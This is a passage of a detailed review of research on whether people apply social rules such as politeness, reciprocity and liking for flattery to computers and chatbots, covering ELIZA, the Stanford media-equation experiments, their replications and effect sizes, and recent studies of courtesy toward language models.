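# Do people apply social rules to language models even when they know they are machines?

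## The claim that people treat computers as social actors, and how it is tested

In research on human-computer interaction, "computers are social actors" (CASA) is the claim that people apply to computers the social rules they use with other people, such as being polite or returning a favour, without believing that computers are people. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University proposed it in the 1990s based on laboratory experiments, many of them with machines that displayed only plain text.

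Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold fluent conversations, give compliments and, in some products, remember earlier sessions. The claim that people treat computers as social actors is therefore relevant to something a great many people now do every day. It also matters for a common proposal to protect people from manipulation by telling them that they are talking to a machine. Telling them will achieve little if their social responses stay the same when they know.

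### ELIZA and its users

The worry that people might treat a program socially even when they know it is a machine goes back to the first chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let a person converse with a computer through a typewriter. ELIZA scanned each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against one of that keyword's templates, and reassembled the pieces as a reply. It turned "I am X" into "How long have you been X", whatever X was. Some keywords ranked above others. Because "everybody" ranked above "I", the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" could lead the program to ask whom in particular the user had in mind. When it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about fifty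 keywords.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users, like the patient, supplied the sense of being understood themselves. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues from the full title of Weizenbaum's paper and from a signed manuscript that he wanted a platform for studying communication between people and machines, so ELIZA may not have been meant as a therapist or even a chatbot. Lane, Hay and colleagues found a printout of the original program in his archives and got it running on an emulated 1960s computer, so anyone can now try it (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

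ELIZA became famous for how its users behaved, but the evidence about their behaviour is thin. Berry and Ciston (2024) collected Weizenbaum's accounts. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to talk to it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote in 1967. By 1976 he had concluded that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". One request for privacy is too little evidence for that conclusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and the secretary was hiding her words from her employer. Berry and Ciston also found that the published conversation between ELIZA and a "young lady" exists in several versions, some edited by hand, and they wondered whether the women in these stories were composites.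 They later came to believe they had identified the secretary.

Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading more understanding into a program's words than the program has. This is a mistake about the machine that a good explanation might correct. The Stanford group made the stranger claim that people can respond socially to a computer without being mistaken about what it is.

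### The media equation and its strong form

Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, reported that people with plenty of computer experience judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in *Computers are social actors*, presented the claim at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, extended it to television and pictures, and to responses to places and moving objects as well as to people. Their slogan was "media equal real life", and they counted thirty-five studies in support of the claim. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed the experiments and attributed the responses to mindlessness, which means acting by habit on a familiar cue without using other relevant information one has.

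In 1992 Nass said that his participants exhibited anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. By 1996 Reeves and Nass had dropped the word, which they took to mean a mistaken belief that an object is human. They thought such beliefs were rare. Nass and Moon argued that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate social behaviour could explain the results. If they were right, the social responses do not come from a false belief that a warning label could correct.

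Reeves and Nass wrote that the media equation applies to everyone and that "thinking will not make it go away". They reported it in every group they had tested, including children, students, business people and technology experts. Their publisher, CSLI Publications, went further and called interactions with computers "identical to real social relationships". The strong form of the claim, then, is that the social response is automatic, and that neither experience with computers nor knowledge of what they are changes it.

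Two pages later, Reeves and Nass weakened this claim considerably. They wrote that people are "quite capable of thinking their way around it", though this takes effort, tends not to happen when they are tired or busy, and is hard to keep up. A viewer at a frightening film can repeat that it is only a movie and feel less afraid, but will lose track of the plot. It is more plausible that social treatment is the default and that thought can override it for a while. Reminding people that their partner is a machine should then reduce social treatment for as long as they attend to the reminder, whereas it should change nothing if the original, stronger claim is true.

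### The recipe behind the experiments

Reeves and Nass describe their method in seven steps. The researcher picks a published finding about how people treat other people and finds the sentence that states the rule, for example that people like to receive praise even when they have not earned it. She replaces the person who gives the praise with a computer, which produces the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. Then she returns to the original report to see how the psychologists tested the rule, and changes only the source of the praise. If a human tutor praised the students, a computer tutor praises them instead. She runs the experiment, checks whether the result matches the one obtained with people, and draws lessons for theory and design.

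The Stanford group also removed most of what might make a computer seem human. In their first experiment on politeness, the machine showed text and buttons on a black-and-white monitor, with no voice, face or icon. The group recruited people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. Both choices made the predicted result less likely. If people still follow a social rule under these conditions, lifelike design cannot be the reason, and a naive belief that computers have feelings is unlikely to be.

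The method is clever, but it does not fully support the strong form of the claim. An experiment that recruits only experienced users can show that a response persists despite experience, but testing whether experience makes any difference would require a comparison group of novices. These experiments also usually lack a group that works with a person instead of a computer. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, wrote that being in a team with a computer had the same effects as being in a team with a person, yet everyone in their experiment worked with a computer. They relied on earlier publications for the human comparison, so the results could match in direction but differ in size.

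Griffin raises a further objection in *The Media Equation*, a textbook chapter named after the book. Reeves and Nass took their idea of interpersonal communication from social psychology, which mostly studies how one person reacts to a stimulus from another. Many communication scholars instead study how two people build shared meaning, which Reeves and Nass's method had not tested. A computer in the 1990s could hardly have taken part in such an exchange, but a language model at least produces the replies needed to test this.

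### What it means to know better

Participants in these experiments "knew better", but the phrase covers three different conditions.

The first sense of knowing is having been told, by an experimenter or through a notice on a screen, that the partner is a machine. A disclosure can guarantee no more than this, and it can't guarantee even this if nobody reads it.

Participants do not always believe what they are told about their partner. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz told some students that they were chatting with a computer program and others that they were chatting with a fellow student. A script produced all the replies. Of the 142 participants, two who had been told "computer program" suspected a person, and ten who had been told "student" suspected that there was no person. The researchers left these twelve out of the analysis. That is a sensible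 way to study belief, but it means that the results describe only people who believed what they were told.

Finally, a person may believe that their partner is a machine but not be thinking about that when they act. In the same way, a cinema-goer who jumps at a monster knows that it is an actor but isn't thinking about that at the time.

Most of the Stanford evidence concerns what participants believed about computers. After the politeness experiments, participants confidently denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer, and Reeves and Nass took this as a sign that the response was unconscious. But the denials came at the end, when an experimenter had just raised the subject, so they do not show whether anyone was considering the question while filling in the questionnaire. Reeves and Nass themselves suspected that people were not. The experiments can therefore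 count against the idea that believing a computer is a machine is enough to prevent a social response, but they do not show what happens when someone is actively thinking about that belief.

### Cue comparisons and label comparisons

Researchers have tested the claim with two designs, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating them as one.

In a cue comparison, everyone knows that the partner is a machine, and the researchers vary its social behaviour or the social situation. In the teammate experiment, Nass and colleagues had 56 students rank twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, exchange information with a computer, and then rank the items again. They told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. The computer supplied the same information in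 both conditions. Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions than the others did.

In a label comparison, researchers tell some people that their partner is human and others that it is a machine, while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. Shechtman and Horowitz made this comparison using the same desert task. In their analysis of 130 students, they counted remarks that dealt with the relationship and not just the task: compliments, advice, questions about the partner's reasons, and sarcasm. Students who thought their partner was human made 11.9 such remarks on average, compared with 2.8 for those who thought it was a computer program.

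These results do not contradict each other, because they come from two different comparisons. A cue comparison takes the average response to a known machine that gives a social cue and subtracts the average response when it gives none. This tests whether people still respond socially when they know the partner is a machine. A label comparison takes the average response to the same cue when people believe the partner is human and subtracts the average response when they know it is a machine. This tests whether knowing makes the response weaker than it would be with a person. Both differences can be well above zero, so people may well be social towards machines and considerably more social towards each other.

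Neither design alone can test the claim that "media equal real life". For the claim to hold, the cue must matter as much with a machine as with a person, so that M₁ − M₀ equals H₁ − H₀. Testing this takes an experiment that varies cue and label together. Shechtman and Horowitz ran one, using a script with a bossy version ("Put it higher") and a deferential one. Students who believed they had a human partner gave more advice and commands of their own when the script was bossy. With a supposed computer program, the two scripts produced no detectable difference. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant, so the media equation failed for this response in this setting.

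A common objection to CASA is that people are responding to the programmer, who is a person. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this objection by giving everyone an identical interaction and telling some people that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with programmers. Griffin describes an experiment of this type in which people who were told about programmers rated the tutoring machine as less competent and less friendly. If everyone had already been thinking of a programmer, the instruction should have made no difference. In Griffin's account, though, the machine also called itself "I" in one group and "this computer" in the other, so the wording may explain part of the result.

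### Effect sizes and replication

Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so it is a poor guide to the size of a difference. An effect size, written d or g, expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The students in Shechtman and Horowitz's study wrote 34.9 words per comment when they believed they were talking to a person and 27.9 when they believed they were talking to a program. Dividing the gap of 7 words by the standard deviation of about 12.7 gives a d of roughly 0.55. For the relationship remarks, d is about 1.2.

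Small experiments estimate such effects imprecisely. With 130 people, an estimate of 0.55 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The first politeness experiment had only 22 participants, so the range around a medium effect would run from below zero to well above 1. Replication is therefore important. A direct replication repeats a study using the same procedure, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea using a different one. If a direct replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or people may have changed since. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret because the new procedure may have caused the failure.

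Tests of CASA with language models are nearly all conceptual replications, because the machine is different. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that the classic experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot with memory adapts to its user over hundreds of exchanges. A social response that has weakened towards desktop computers may still be strong towards chatbots, and how people respond to a chatbot in the first session may not reliably predict how they respond in the five-hundredth.

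## Politeness to computers and chatbots

Of the Stanford group's studies of social responses to computers, a later researcher has repeated the one on politeness most faithfully, so it is a good test of how well the early results hold up. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when someone else does. Reeves and Nass give the example of a reader of their book, who would probably say it was fine if one of them phoned to ask, but might be less kind if a stranger did. If people apply this rule to computers, they should rate a computer more highly when it asks about itself than when another computer asks about it.

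### The tutoring experiment

Nass, Steuer and Tauber published a test of this prediction in 1994. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) gave the full account and added a further experiment. Thirty Stanford undergraduates came for what they believed was a lesson from a computer. The screen showed each student twenty facts about American culture, such as that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and the student marked how much she already knew about each on a three-point scale. The experimenter had told the students that the program would choose facts to suit them from a stock of a thousand, but everyone got the same twenty in the same order. The researchers used this story to make the session feel like an exchange rather than like reading a list.

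The computer then gave each student a multiple-choice test of twelve questions and marked it. It told every student that the same eight answers were correct. With each mark, it also praised its own teaching, in phrases such as "this computer performed extremely well". This self-praise made it clear to the students that the polite response would be to agree that the computer had done well.

Finally, the students rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful" described the tutoring and the scoring. Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper. The program referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I", and never mentioned feelings.

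Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 for students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 for those who answered on the other one. Answers also varied less among students on the same computer, with an average standard deviation per item of 2.0, against 2.5 in the other group. The researchers had predicted this too, reasoning that white lies tend to vary less from person to person than honest opinions do. Nass, Moon and Carney found that the paper group also gave lower and more varied ratings than the group on the same computer. They then repeated the experiment with thirty people and computers that spoke, and found the same pattern.

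The gap could come from the delay rather than from politeness. By the time a student has walked to the next room, the effect of the computer's praise for itself may have faded a little. The paper group is only a partial check on this because, as the original researchers pointed out, people may answer differently on paper whatever the subject.

The size of the gap is also suspicious. Heyselaar quotes a t value of 3.5 for it. With two groups of ten, this converts to an effect size as follows:

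d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.6

This is twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. It would mean that the average student on the same computer gave a kinder rating than about 94 per cent of the students next door. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6. Accounts differ on whether 20 or 22 people took part in this comparison, but the estimate is at least 1.5 either way.

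With ten people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, about nine in ten such studies would find no significant difference, and the rest would report an effect at least three times its true size. The Stanford group found the pattern twice, which would take some luck if the true effect was that small, unless other attempts went unpublished.

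### Heyselaar's replication

Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She worked from the original scripts, with the same facts, test and self-praise by the computer, but used a modern desktop computer and left out the paper questionnaire. Her 132 participants had an average age of about 23, and three quarters were women. Seventy-four participants rated the computer on the machine they had learned from, and the other 58 on an identical machine next door.

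Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and the tiny difference between them was in the opposite direction to the one predicted (effect size −0.03). Their answers also varied about equally, with average standard deviations of 2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other.

Heyselaar's null result rules out an effect as large as the original study's, but not a small one. For groups of 74 and 58 people, the standard error of d is about √(1/74 + 1/58), or 0.175, which gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.37 to 0.31. The original estimate of 1.6 is far outside this interval, as is 0.6, the lower end of the original study's own interval. An effect of 0.2 is well inside it. Heyselaar had planned her sample to detect a medium effect of 0.5. She would have needed almost 800 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

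Her title therefore claims more than her data can support. She tested only one social rule, and people may still be slightly polite to desktop computers. She accepts that the other Stanford findings need their own direct replications. (In a related study, *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) had already failed to reproduce an experiment in which people returned a computer's favours.) But her result seriously weakens the claim that everyone is automatically polite to computers. If that were true, 132 students should have been enough to show it.

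### Why the difference might have disappeared

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing. A machine that taught them, marked their work and commented on it was new to them, whereas to students in 2022 it was an old-fashioned quiz. In her view, people treat a technology as a social actor while it is emerging and stop once they are used to it. She warns that people may stop treating chatbots this way within a generation.

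Novelty does not easily explain the gap between the two groups in the first experiments. Heyselaar suggests that it may have inflated the ratings, because people tend to be enthusiastic about new technology. But both groups had the same new tutor, so enthusiasm should have raised both averages and left the gap unchanged. To explain the gap, novelty would have to make people spare the computer's feelings, which is different from liking it. The explanation is also too flexible. Unless researchers measure novelty separately, they can always describe the technology in a failed study as no longer new. Heyselaar sorts earlier studies by whether their technology was new at the time, and counts a talking navigation system in 2005 as novel but a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar.

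Studies with unfamiliar devices do not support the explanation much either. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, gave 25 people seven tasks on a handheld computer or an early smartphone. None had used a handheld computer before. When the device was in front of them, they named fewer things they liked about it and more they disliked. Their opinions depended much more on how well the tasks had gone than on whether the device was present. The group was small for a study of five devices, and someone who has just struggled with a clumsy device has fresh reasons to complain. Still, the technology was new to these people, and they were less polite about it when it was in front of them.

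In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 people hold a short conversation with a robot. Robots were also unfamiliar to most people at the time. Each participant then evaluated the robot by answering questions from the same robot, from a different robot, or on a tablet. Ratings were no higher when the robot asked about itself. With about 36 people per group, the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of 1.6 standard deviations, but it did not have a good chance of detecting effects smaller than two thirds of a standard deviation. Leichtmann and Nitsch acknowledge that their sample was small.

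Heyselaar mentions a rival explanation that she did not test, which is that people today may assume that computers share their data. A student who believes that the machine next door will pass her answers on has a reason to be polite to both. The averages fit this explanation. The different-computer group rose from 4.5 in 1994 to 5.7, while the same-computer group barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7. If politeness had simply died out, the same-computer group should have dropped to about 4.5, the honest rating that the different-computer group gave in 1994.

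This is suggestive, but it would be a mistake to lean on it.

The two sets of ratings come from different countries and generations, and perhaps from different scales, since Heyselaar used a nine-point scale and other accounts of the original study mention ten points. Heyselaar also dropped the paper questionnaire, which would have been the natural test because nobody thinks that a sheet of paper reports back to the computer.

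An older experiment did compare ratings given on the same computer with ratings given on paper. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, taught facts about animals to 33 university students and 39 children aged ten to twelve, with a test and an evaluation modelled on the Stanford procedure. The adults' overall ratings averaged 3.70 out of 5 on the computer and 3.65 on paper. Their average ratings of the tutoring and the scoring, the two things the Stanford students had judged, were practically identical. Using a desktop or a handheld computer made no difference. Shared data cannot explain this result. Thirty years of growing familiarity cannot explain it either, because Chiasson found it only five years after the full Stanford write-up.

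The children's answers were less clear. They were enthusiastic about everything, and on most questions their ratings were similar wherever they answered. But they rated the computer itself 4.49 when they answered on it and 4.03 when they answered on paper, a difference of about one standard deviation. The adults also rated the computer higher when they answered on it, 3.86 against 3.68, though a gap of that size could easily be chance in a group of 33. The children's rating of the computer is the strongest sign of politeness in any of the failed replications, though it is one of several results that Chiasson checked.

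Other studies have found social responses where these did not. Heyselaar describes the record as mixed and lists work on websites by Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula and on smartphones by Carolus and colleagues among the successes. The replication atlas of FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, can give a wrong impression of that record. Its entry for the 1999 paper, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, lists only the attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch, which it marks as failed, and omits Chiasson's thesis.

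The effect was probably never close to 1.6. Small studies exaggerate the effects they detect, and no later study of desktops, handhelds or robots has come close to the original figure for adults. Experiments of this size can't show whether people in 1994 were somewhat polite to computers and have since stopped, or were only ever slightly polite. A fair test would need several hundred people, a group that answers on paper, and a second computer that participants know to be offline.

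All these experiments are cue comparisons. In a label comparison, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told some participants that their interviewer was human and others that it was a computer. Participants made more effort to please or appease the interviewer when told it was human. So even where people show some courtesy towards machines, believing that a person is asking seems to add to it.

### Courtesy in conversations with chatbots

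The tutoring experiment would be easy to adapt to a language model. People would work on a task with a chatbot, read its favourable review of its own help, and then rate it in the same conversation, in a conversation with a different model, or on a plain form. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would have to settle whether users see the chatbot asking for the rating as the one that helped them, a question that did not arise in 1994. Users who open a new conversation with the same model may feel that they are talking to the same partner or to a new one. A different model under the same brand name might feel more like the original than the same model under another name.

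It would be useful to know whether people rate a chatbot more kindly when it asks for the rating itself, because many chatbots ask for one in the same window where they have just helped. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they had talked to an AI interviewer rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear, impartial and compassionate, with compassion scoring lowest. These ratings may show that the interviewer was good, or that people were being polite to it. Telling the two apart would require a second group that rated the interviewer elsewhere.

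Researchers have mostly measured politeness by counting polite words. In the largest experiment, reported in *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), 1,684 people completed a series of written tasks with a conversational AI system. The researchers measured politeness from linguistic markers in what people typed. Politeness fell as the conversation went on, rose briefly when the second task began, and then fell again. It fell faster than in a benchmark set of conversations between people.

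The rise at the second task suggests that some of this courtesy comes from starting a task. People greet each other and word their first request carefully before turning to the task itself, and they may do the same with a chatbot. The comparison with human conversations resembles a label comparison but is less convincing, because Lazebnik and colleagues took the benchmark from an existing dataset and did not randomly assign people to a human or an AI partner. Differences in the tasks or the people may therefore account for part of the gap.

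Participants were randomly assigned to see the system with no icon, a robot icon or a human face, and politeness lasted longer with the human face. CASA predicts this kind of result, since a small image gives nobody a reason to think that the program has changed. The result also shows that politeness can depend on a product's design and not only on what users know.

In the experiment, frequent users of AI at first looked less polite than others, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between people, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. Younger participants were less polite overall. The result for daily users suggests that politeness to machines isn't only a reaction to their novelty, because daily users should then have been the first to lose it. The result is a correlation, though, and people who enjoy chatting to an AI may both use it more and speak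 to it more kindly. The data also date from May to July 2024, when talking to chatbots was still a new habit.

People also show some courtesy in everyday conversations with assistants, but it is limited. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed thirty chats in which people followed a recipe with an assistant's help. A person behind the scenes supplied the assistant's replies. Sixteen of the thirty users were brisk and typed little more than "next" to move on. Seven were regularly polite, with thanks, compliments and reassurance when the assistant apologised. Six asked many questions and were moderately polite. One was so courteous that they apologised to the assistant for asking about a quantity again.

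Elsweiler and colleagues interpret the brisk style as a sign that users were treating the assistant as a machine. That may be right, but the study had no group that knew it was cooking with a human helper, and a cook with a pan on the stove might also say "next" to a friend. Better evidence comes from Lumer and Buschmeier, who found that people reserved softened, indirect requests for human partners and were more direct and commanding with an AI (cited in Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026, *Talking Past the Machine*).

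Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between people to study accommodation, the tendency of speakers to become more alike as they talk. They measured how similar each pair of neighbouring messages was in vocabulary, grammar, emotional tone and polite expressions. Between people, replies were more similar to messages that contained hedges and softening words. When ChatGPT wrote such a message, the user's reply was less similar. Polite phrasing by a chatbot therefore does not automatically lead the user to adopt the same style.

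This link was weak, and the two sets of conversations differ in more than whether the partner was a person or ChatGPT. The human pairs were equals chatting about set topics with background reading available, while ChatGPT's users wanted help with their own needs. Someone who asks for code and gets a polite reply has little reason to be polite back. The researchers checked that changes of topic and message length did not explain the result, but they could not make the purposes of the conversations the same.

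### What a typed "please" shows

Being polite to a chatbot is weaker evidence for CASA than rating a computer more favorably when answering on that same computer. Students in the tutoring experiment gave these higher ratings and denied having done so, whereas a person who types "thank you" knows she has typed it and may have a good reason.

Some people are polite to chatbots because they believe courtesy produces better answers, and there is some evidence that it does. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies from five language models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored the replies on qualities such as clarity, depth and coherence. Polite prompts improved the average quality by up to 11 per cent, but the benefit varied with the model and the language. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential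 and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. A user who says "please" for this reason is operating the machine, like someone who learns which keywords work best in a search engine.

The style of a request also affects how much information the user gets. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. When the simulated user was curious and engaged, replies were up to 90 per cent longer and contained up to 38 per cent more pieces of information than when the user was curt, though they contained less information for their length. Users who notice this have a reason to be sociable that is unrelated to the program's feelings.

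This motive explains a "please" at the start of a request better than a "thanks" after the last answer, when the user wants nothing more. Habit can explain both. Elsweiler and colleagues note that "please" is a routine part of a request in British English, while Americans often avoid it, especially between people of unequal power. How often people type "please" may therefore depend more on where they grew up than on what they think of chatbots. The most polite cook in the study's thirty conversations never typed "please", but showed politeness through thanks, praise and hints such as "I'm ready for the next step".

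People may also be polite to protect their self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as considerate may not want to bark orders at anything, or may worry that being rude to a chatbot will make her ruder to colleagues. Asking people about their motives would help only to a degree, because what they report about their manners can differ from what they do, as the Stanford participants' denials show. According to research that Elsweiler and colleagues cite, people are more likely to describe themselves as polite to more advanced AI systems. This could mean that they are more polite to those systems, or that they find it easier to admit being polite to an impressive one.

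A better way to separate these motives is to change the machine's social cues and keep everything else the same. Lazebnik and colleagues did this with the machine's picture, and people stayed polite for longer when they saw a human face. Random assignment spreads habits, self-images and beliefs about good prompts evenly over the groups, so the difference must come from something about the face and not from any of these alone. This makes the experiment more informative than any count of how many people say "please". The face may still work by triggering a habit, which is close to Nass and Moon's theory of mindlessness.

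Voice may be another such cue. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 25 university students used ChatGPT by text or by voice. With voice, the students used more polite expressions and rated the system as more conscious. The experiment cannot show whether they were more polite because the system seemed more conscious. People phrase things differently when they speak than when they type, whoever they are addressing, and a voice may raise both politeness and the impression of consciousness without either causing the other. To find out, researchers would have to test far more than 25 people and also compare speech and typing with a human partner.

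## Flattery, similarity, teams and stereotypes

The politeness experiments measured how people treat a computer. The Stanford group also studied how people judge a computer when it praises them, when an experimenter assigns it to their team, and when it speaks in a man's or a woman's voice. These studies were also cue comparisons, in which only the machine's manner or role differed. Language models make the findings more important in practice, because a model can flatter its user at length and imitate almost any personality its developer describes.

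### Praise that people know is empty

People tend to like a flatterer even when they can tell that the compliments are insincere. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether this holds for computers by having 41 people play a guessing game with one. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. If it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to help it do better in future. This description comes from *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* (Miura and Nittono, 2011), which later repeated the procedure in Japan.

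The computer praised these questions in two of the three groups. Fogg and Nass told one of these groups that the praise was based on what they had typed, and told the other that it had nothing to do with their work. The third group got generic feedback. Compared with the third group, people who received the empty praise were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer. People who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way.

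This result is more surprising than the politeness result. The players knew they were dealing with a machine, and the researchers had told them that its compliments carried no information about them. If they accepted this, believing the praise cannot be why they felt better.

Some of Fogg and Nass's players may have half believed the computer's compliments, even though they had been told the comments were random. Miura and Nittono told their players the same thing, but when asked later how far the comments had reflected their performance, the players gave an average answer of 4.9 on a ten-point scale.

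The original experiment was also small, with about 14 people per group. A difference between two groups had to reach roughly three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the effects it detected are probably exaggerated. The experiment was also too small to show that empty and sincere praise work equally well. As in the teammate experiment, the comparison with people came from earlier publications.

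### Attempts to repeat the flattery effect

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) used the same game to test whether the effect depends on experience with computers. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that flattery improved the mood of experienced users and raised their opinion of the computer's performance, but inexperienced users did not show this pattern. Most people in an informal survey had expected experienced users to respond less socially, since they should be more aware that a computer is a tool.

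The researchers attributed this to mindlessness. A well-practised task needs less attention, so experienced users are more likely to react to a compliment without thinking. If this is right, familiarity strengthens social responses, whereas under Heyselaar's novelty explanation for the failed politeness replication, familiarity weakens them. But the experienced users also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth. People who believe a compliment have an ordinary reason to be pleased by it, so mindlessness isn't needed to explain their response.

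The closest test of whether flattery makes people like a computer is a pair of experiments by Miura and Nittono. In the first, 72 students answered quiz questions and received praise, criticism or no comment. Their ratings of the computer's friendliness averaged 4.03 out of 7 both with and without praise. Some students wrote that the praise was hard to believe or had made them angry, and the researchers suspected that these students had taken it as sarcasm. The program sometimes told students who had just got a question wrong that it was surprised by their mistake.

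For the second experiment, the researchers simplified the messages, returned to the animal game and analysed 50 players. Praise made people calmer, but its effect on friendliness ratings was again negligible, at 4.61 compared with 4.58 for no comment. Criticism lowered the rating to 3.69, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. With fewer than 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from praise. The results suggest that a computer loses more goodwill by criticising people than it gains by praising them. People may not be applying a social rule here, since a program that keeps telling you that your questions are poor is unpleasant to use.

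Other studies found that flattery did make people like the computer more. In a trivia game, Lee (2008) varied the computer's gender and whether it communicated through a cartoon character with text or through synthetic speech. Miura and Nittono report that players found the flattering computer more likeable and more trustworthy. In a later experiment, described in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?*, Lee (2010) again found that players thought the flattering computer more socially attractive, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to reject its answers.

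Lee then gave some players a second task to do at the same time, and the suspicion disappeared among those players. This supports a version of the mindlessness theory in which people need spare attention to doubt a flatterer. It also fits Reeves and Nass's concession that people can think their way around a social response when they are not too busy. But in Lee's other experiment in the same article, flattery made people less willing to accept the computer's suggestions only if they scored low on a measure of rational thinking. If doubt requires careful thought, flattery should have had this effect on the high scorers instead.

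Making the computer seem more human did not reliably strengthen the effect of its flattery. In *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), Lee compared synthetic speech with a recorded human voice and found that the recorded voice did not make flattery more effective. Miura and Nittono found no sign that flattered people were more likely to change an answer at the computer's suggestion or to agree to extra work when it asked.

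The flattery effect has therefore replicated better than the politeness effect, but only in part. Several later experiments found that praise from a computer improved how people felt or what they thought of the computer, though the results differ on which of these changed and for whom. None found that flattery made people follow the computer's advice.

### Computers as teammates

Nass, Fogg and Moon's desert survival experiment, often cited as proof that people will treat a computer as a teammate, tested two ways of creating a team, and only one worked. The researchers told half the students that they would share the computer's evaluation. Separately, they told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer". The others were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer".

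Students who shared an evaluation with the computer moved further towards its ranking, by about 0.9 standard deviations, and thought they had been more cooperative, by about 1.4. These are large effects, converted from the published test statistics. The same students also felt more similar to the computer, although the program had built its ranking from each student's own so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Being on the blue team made no detectable difference on any measure.

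This matters because the team name was the more purely social of the two cues. A student who will get the same mark as the computer has a practical reason to take an interest in its answers and try to agree with it. That does not easily explain why students who shared an evaluation with the computer also found its information friendlier. But people who are pleased with a partner often rate it higher on everything, and Nass and colleagues acknowledged that all their questionnaire scales might measure one general feeling.

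They argued that the number of participants was unlikely to explain the team name's failure, because the test statistics were so small. This argument is weak because, with about 28 students on each side, a result near zero is compatible with a true effect of up to half a standard deviation in either direction.

Johnson and Gardner had another explanation, which was that the Stanford students had no rival group. Classic experiments on group loyalty always involve one, and people in them favour their own group even when the researchers have formed it on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one painter over another. Johnson and Gardner therefore divided students into red and blue teams in the same room. For some students the team consisted only of people, and for others the computers also had the team's colours. A control group worked alone. Everyone received suggestions from a computer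 on two tasks, then filled in a questionnaire on paper to avoid any politeness effect.

In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005), team membership had no significant effect across all 60 students. The researchers then split the students by self-rated experience with computers. Team membership still had no significant effect among the 32 less experienced students. Among the 28 more experienced ones, those with a computer on their team thought less of its information and were less influenced by it. Their final rankings in the desert task differed from the computer's by an average of 32.7 points, compared with 13.7 for experienced students in all-human teams and 20.8 for those who worked alone.

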